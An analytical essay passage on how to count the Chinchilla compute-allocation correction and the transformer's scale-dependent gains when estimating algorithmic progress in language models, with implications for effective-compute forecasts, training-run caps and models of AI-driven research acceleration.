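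Much of the measured efficiency gain disappears when compute is held constant. In Forethought's comparison, which uses the first version of the reconstruction, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if budgets grow as they did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rises only 155-fold and doubles about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain comes from the transformer, and rebalancing adds just 7 percent. Rebalancing would add more at a larger fixed budget, but the gain would still occur only once.

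Tadepalli goes further in a model of how AI might speed up AI research with a fixed supply of compute. The model keeps only the part of the reconstructed gain that does not depend on scale, which is 2.6-fold. Spread over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, that is about 9 percent a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for the full 3,360-fold gain. This is a cautious choice for such a model because it leaves out all the gains from the transformer as well as from rebalancing, and the transformer does save compute at a fixed budget. The estimate can therefore change greatly depending on its purpose.

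### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The weakest part of the reconstruction is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP in the first version, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and a much wider one of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range includes Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold, so the two methods do not contradict each other, but it also includes estimates that differ from theirs by a factor of 40. The gain is probably in the thousands, but the evidence does not support a figure as exact as 3,360.

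Small errors in the fitted slopes cause most of this spread. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.35, an error of 0.1 in that exponent changes the total by a factor of about 3 over five orders of magnitude of compute, which is almost as large as the whole rebalancing gain.

Tuning could produce such an error, because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at many scales, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A thorough search for better LSTM settings at each size might narrow the gap or change its slope. They tried to treat the two designs fairly by tuning the learning rate for both and removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also chose a single-layer LSTM because it did better than a two-layer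 one at both the smallest and largest sizes they tested. Still, nobody has trained a well-tuned LSTM with close to 10^22 FLOP.

The rebalancing figure has a different problem, which is that its formula does not match the experiments it is applied to. In the first version, the reducible loss of the team's transformers falls as C^-0.094, while in the Chinchilla formula with the original constants it falls as C^-0.154. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of text and tokenizer, and their exponent is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that they cite from Porian and colleagues. The irreducible loss also differs, at 1.9 in the experiments and 1.69 in the formula.

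This matters because the slope converts a difference in loss into a difference in compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formula puts the reducible loss under the Kaplan rule 22 percent above the best attainable. Closing that gap is equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute with the formula's slope, but about 8-fold with the slope from the experiments. Neither number is reliable, since fitting the whole loss formula to the team's own text would also change the size of the gap. But the difference between them means that the split between the transformer and rebalancing could be quite wrong even if the total is right.

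The split also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule. For those who did not follow it closely, part of the 3.7 belongs to the first step. Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate provides no causal evidence that rebalancing drove progress.

Finally, the reconstruction leaves out some improvements and may undervalue others. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that better tokenizers save up to a factor of 1.68 and better training text up to a factor of 3, but they exclude both as too uncertain. Including both at these maximums would raise the total to about 17,000. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training text, partly because losses on different texts are hard to compare.

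The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may also be too low. In the comments on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the paper, one reader cites experiments that suggest a gain of 3 when one in eight parameters is active and 6 when one in 32 is. Those gains require training on three or six times as many tokens per active parameter as for a dense model, so comparing the two designs at the same ratio understates the gain. Replacing the 2 with 3 or 6 would raise the total to about 5,000 or 10,000 and lower the share of rebalancing to 15 or 14 percent.

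## Whether counting the rebalancing inflates estimates of progress

If efficiency is measured against the Kaplan rule, a developer who adopted the Chinchilla rule and has discovered nothing since still seems to become more efficient every year, because training budgets keep growing and the saving grows with them. Critics regard this growth as an artifact of the accounting. Defenders reply that the saved compute is real and that finding the saving took research. Both sides accept that switching rules saved compute, but they disagree mainly about whether the later growth in the saving counts as progress.

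### The case against counting it

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that developers always try to tune a model's settings, so the settings have always been close to their best values, with the Kaplan rule as the only exception. Byrnes therefore treats a well-tuned transformer as a single idea that includes the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30 percent a year.

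Byrnes imagines a field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarges its training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025 as a result, a researcher who measures from the LSTM will report a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms stayed the same after 2018. Byrnes attributes that gain to compute, and treats the Chinchilla correction the same way.

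An estimate of progress that starts with GPT-3, in 2020, counts the correction but leaves out the mistake that made it necessary. GPT-2, from 2019, was already close to the Chinchilla ratio or above it. If the return to that ratio in 2022 was progress, then the move away from it in 2020 was a setback of about the same size. An estimate that starts in 2019 includes both changes, and they roughly cancel.

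The gains from rebalancing are also limited. Byrnes points out that work on hardware efficiency cannot produce endless exponential gains, because a chip's utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. Rebalancing has much less room left for improvement. With the refitted constants, a developer whose ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong by a factor of 2 wastes about 4 percent of the compute, and one who is wrong by a factor of 4 wastes about 16 percent. Developers who already use roughly the right ratio can therefore gain almost nothing more from rebalancing. New network designs and better text can change the best ratio, but finding it again only avoids a small loss.

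### The case for counting it

The forum writer johnswentworth takes the opposite view in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*. He groups Chinchilla with better prompting and fine-tuning and concludes, "That's all algorithmic progress, strategically speaking". His reasoning is that each gets better results from the same compute by using it differently.

The usual definitions support counting the rebalancing as progress. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, and a better allocation achieves that. Gundlach and colleagues count allocation as part of the training algorithm. Rebalancing also fits well with Sanderson and colleagues' definition of a compute-dependent advance, which is one whose main benefits appear at large scale, even if someone first thought of it with less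 compute.

The rebalancing can still count as progress even if the Kaplan rule was a mistake, since many improvements look like corrected mistakes in hindsight. Moving normalization from after each block of the network to before it also corrected a poor early choice, and nobody objects to counting that. The Kaplan rule came from a careful study by leading researchers, and other developers took it seriously for two years. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it through ordinary research, training more than 400 models, and a history of the field should include that work.

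Forecasters also have a practical reason to count the rebalancing. To explain why frontier models improved between 2020 and 2023, they need the savings at frontier budgets, and savings at 10^18 FLOP are of little use. With the refitted constants, a developer who had copied GPT-3's proportions could have saved more than a third of the training compute by rebalancing. Forecasters who ignored this saving would credit the improvement to something else.

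However, johnswentworth's argument about strategy depends on the size of the gain. johnswentworth guesses that Chinchilla was worth at least a factor of 4 and compares this with an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Both numbers now look wrong. Developers who used the proportions of GPT-3 or Megatron-Turing NLG could have saved a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. Chinchilla was therefore worth less than one year of growth in compute. It can still count as algorithmic progress, but it is poor evidence that algorithms were improving faster than compute was growing.

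Counting the savings as a single gain in 2022 would satisfy most of both arguments. Hoffmann and colleagues would get credit for the compute that developers saved by switching, and nothing would be added in later years, when nobody discovered anything new about allocation. Counting the later growth in savings too would mean assuming that developers would have followed the Kaplan rule at every larger budget, which the sizes of real models make unlikely.

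### Four ways of counting

The table compares four ways to count the rebalancing, to show how much the choice matters. For each, it spreads the saving over the six years from 2020 to 2026 and combines it with progress of 2.8-fold a year, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues found with a method that largely leaves the rebalancing out. Their data end in 2023, so the combined rates are only an illustration.

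| Way of counting | Saving | Combined yearly rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed budget of 10^20 FLOP | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.8 to 2.9 | Improvement for someone whose compute does not grow |
| At 10^26 FLOP, against the Kaplan rule | 17 to 39 | 4.5 to 5.2 | The cost of still following the 2020 rule today |
| Against the models developers built | 1.6 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 3.3 | Compute that developers could save by switching |
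| Not at all | 1 | 2.8 | Progress from everything else |

**Counting at a fixed small budget** suits a university group, or a forecast in which compute stops growing. The choice of budget matters, since at 10^22 FLOP the saving is already 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold with the refitted constants. Other gains also shrink at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress since 2012 may come to only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement they expect from Moore's law over ten years.

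At the current frontier, the estimated saving of 17- to 39-fold uses the refitted constants, and the lower end also halves the Kaplan budget to match the 2020 definition of compute. With the original constants, the saving would be 130-fold and the combined rate would be 6.3-fold a year. These figures are reasonable answers to the narrow question of how much more compute a developer would need now under the 2020 rule, but they are misleading as a description of the past six years, because no developer started from a Kaplan-rule model at this scale and then improved on it.

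Using the models developers built as the baseline is the best choice for explaining what happened in the industry. The rebalancing then adds only 8 to 19 percent a year over the six years, and nearly all of that belongs in the year or two after March 2022. The drawback is that someone must choose which older models to compare with.

Leaving the rebalancing out is right for anyone who wants to predict new discoveries, because developers have already made this one and can gain almost nothing more from it. It is also the natural choice when the baseline already divides its compute well between model size and training data, as the LSTM does in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

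Counting the rebalancing substantially inflates an estimate of progress only when the baseline is the strict Kaplan rule and the compute budget is large. Most published estimates don't use that baseline. The best-known estimate treats parameters and data separately, and several others start after 2022 or use too little compute for the effect to matter.

### Effective compute

Forecasters can make a larger error when they combine algorithms and compute into one number, effective compute, which is the amount of compute an older method would need to match a new model. If a new method is three times as efficient at every scale, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the real budget tenfold then raises effective compute tenfold, whichever older method is the reference.

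This no longer holds when the reference is the Kaplan rule. With the refitted constants, a well-divided run of 10^23 FLOP matches a Kaplan-rule run of about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and one of 10^25 FLOP matches a Kaplan-rule run of about 9 × 10^26. Effective compute has therefore grown about 1,300-fold, although the real budget has grown 100-fold and the model has improved exactly as much as 100 times more compute should improve it. The extra factor of 13 appears because the Kaplan rule uses compute less efficiently as budgets grow, so matching a well-divided run takes a growing multiple of that run's compute.

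The number is correct in its own unit, but the forecaster will make an error by converting it into capability at a rate taken from models that divide compute well between parameters and data. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes such a conversion. The post gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in effective compute during the first year after AI fully automates AI research. It then estimates that each tenfold increase would raise an AI system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations of the ability of people in a profession.

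The conversion rate comes partly from exam scores. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, and Redwood Research treats GPT-3.5 as equivalent to a compute-optimal model trained with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4. The rate therefore applies to compute divided well between model size and data, and a 100-fold increase in such compute is worth 2.4 standard deviations. Measured against the Kaplan rule, the same increase would seem to be worth about 3.7. The post avoids this error because it does not use the Kaplan rule, but a reader could introduce it by using a rate of progress measured against that rule.

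Byrnes suspects similar double counting in a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year in 2025. Suppose a company buys more chips, its efficiency in using them falls from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers restore it to 60 percent. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. An outsider who has already counted the new chips as growth in compute would count part of the same improvement twice. Byrnes is unsure whether Amodei's figure includes such gains.

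### Progress with compute held constant

Forethought, a research organization, asked in August 2026 what scale-dependent gains would mean if compute stopped growing. Forecasters care because AI systems might soon do AI research themselves. If better algorithms alone could keep making these systems more capable, progress might become extremely fast even with a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought bases its answer on the first version of the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimates doubling times of about 7 months for growing compute budgets and 13 months for a constant budget of 10^18 FLOP. In that version, the transformer and the rebalancing together account for 91 percent of the gains at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*.

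The later revision hardly affects the comparison. Extending the latest figures to the same budgets gives roughly 8,700-fold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP and 125-fold at 10^18 FLOP, down from 21,400-fold and 155-fold. Over the eight years that Forethought considers, the doubling times become about 7 and 14 months, so progress at a constant small budget is still about half as fast as at the large one.

Forethought's conclusion does not depend on the rebalancing. In the first version, efficiency gains are 138 times larger at the 2025 budget than at 10^18 FLOP. The rebalancing contributes a factor of about 9 to that difference and the Kaplan-sized transformer a factor of about 15, so the rebalancing accounts for 45 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. With the refitted constants, its share falls to about 30 percent. The rebalancing has a share only because the reconstruction uses the Kaplan rule as an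 intermediate step. Without that step, the whole 138-fold difference would come from the transformer.

Even the 13-month doubling time is probably too optimistic as a forecast of progress at constant compute, because most of the gain behind it came from the switch to the transformer, which is over. The reconstruction's remaining gains, spread over eight years, imply a doubling time of nearly six years. That estimate is too pessimistic because it leaves out better training text, reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

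Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress. If each new level of compute makes different improvements possible, past progress predicts future progress less well, and researchers with a larger but constant stock of compute might still have many discoveries to make. The rebalancing barely supports this idea, because it was one correction with a known limit. The transformer is a better example, since nobody knew beforehand how far its advantage would grow.

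Ho doubts that scale dependence explains everything. In Epoch AI's essay, he observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. The transformer and the rebalancing can't explain that improvement, because their gains grow only when training compute does.

### Limits on training runs and on research

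Forethought draws two policy conclusions, the first about caps on the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters worry that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so developers could eventually build dangerous systems under the cap. They therefore also propose restricting AI research, which they admit is controversial. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on larger budgets, efficiency under a cap would improve more slowly than threefold a year, and there would be less need to restrict research.

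The rebalancing barely affects this argument. Developers under such a cap already know the Chinchilla rule, so it would not help them improve further. Excluding it from past progress would not change the threefold rate much either, if that rate comes from Ho and colleagues. The argument depends on how much of the remaining past progress came from the transformer, and on whether data and later training stages keep improving at a constant budget.

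Forethought also concludes that governments could not easily hold back algorithms while letting compute grow, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes more obvious at larger compute budgets. A badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, but any researcher who tried one would notice the improvement.

The history of the Chinchilla rule is more informative here, but it offers evidence for both sides. Byrnes suggests that researchers found the error soon after it began to matter, which fits Forethought's view. At 10^20 FLOP, correcting the error saved almost nothing, so developers had no reason to look for it, but at Gopher's budget it would have saved about half the compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that limited compute could prevent researchers from recognizing important improvements.

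However, researchers could have found the correct rule without frontier budgets. Byrnes also suggests that the necessary experiments were very expensive because they involved many massive training runs. Yet Porian and colleagues recovered an exponent close to Chinchilla's from runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about one twelve-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues used budgets of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP in the experiments that gave their clearest result. Porian and colleagues knew which answer to look for, but their work shows that careful tuning would have been enough to find it. A cap on large runs would have removed much of the reason to look for the Chinchilla rule, but researchers could still have found it.

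### Models that multiply algorithms by compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the same problem in an appendix. Economists who model AI progress often write capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute:

capability = A × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, and capability is measured in units of compute. Under this formula, a tenfold improvement in algorithms is worth as much as ten times the compute, at any scale and without limit. The appendix concludes that the work of Gundlach and colleagues rules this formula out as a description of the past, because most gains were larger at larger scales. It offers an extreme alternative:

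capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone supplies more compute. AI systems that automated research on a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful improvements.

Measured from the Kaplan rule, the rebalancing behaves much like this extreme case. At very large budgets, the Kaplan-rule compute needed to match a well-divided run grows roughly as T^2.0 with the original constants and as T^1.8 with the refitted ones. For a fixed budget, the gain is also capped at what the best allocation achieves. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows more slowly. From the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the LSTM compute needed to match a modern transformer grows as about T^1.4.

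But the exponent of nearly 2 describes how badly the Kaplan rule would perform at budgets where nobody used it. If the reference is a transformer with compute divided well between parameters and data, the exponent is exactly 1 and the ordinary product formula works. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is better evidence against that formula, because the LSTM was the best design language researchers had for years, and simply changing the balance of parameters and data would not have removed its disadvantage. That evidence still depends on a long extrapolation from small experiments.

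The appendix also gives a reason the past pattern might not continue if compute stopped growing. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to increase. With a fixed budget, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change: the kind of improvement people find depends on which inputs are cheap or plentiful. If the effect is strong, rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips remains possible, and a cap on training runs would be less effective than Forethought suggests.

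The Chinchilla rule fits the first half of this explanation, because growing budgets made it valuable to know how to allocate compute. It does not help with the second half, because at a fixed budget, redirected effort could gain at most a few percent from a better balance between parameters and text. Any rapid progress would have to come from new network designs, better data or better training methods.

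The choice of growth rate has a large effect on the paper's main calculation, an estimate of when AI research would begin to speed itself up. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an assumption the paper takes from Ho and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. A rough estimate from recent models puts the increase at 9 percent at most.

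The same paper interprets Gundlach and colleagues' results as growth of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With everything else unchanged, the small-scale rate raises the threshold from 15 percent to about 42 percent, and the frontier rate raises it to about 18 percent. Treating the rebalancing differently would barely change the 15 percent, because the threefold rate used to calculate it already largely excludes the rebalancing. The large difference between 18 and 42 percent again comes from the transformer, when the comparison uses transformers that divide their compute well between model size and training data.

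Researchers disagree about what this implies for an acceleration driven by software alone. Ho considers it less likely than before, because existing models ignore the role of growing training runs, but he does not rule it out. One reader of Byrnes's essay similarly takes the work of Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that pure software gains will level off early. Byrnes instead expects sudden progress after some future change of approach, and he cites the history of language models in support. On his view, researchers get close to a new method's limits soon after adopting it. The Chinchilla episode fits that pattern, since the field lost a factor of about 1.6 to 2.9 in compute efficiency and recovered it within two years. But Byrnes calls such analogies weak evidence, and a single corrected error cannot show how much room for improvement a different kind of AI would have.
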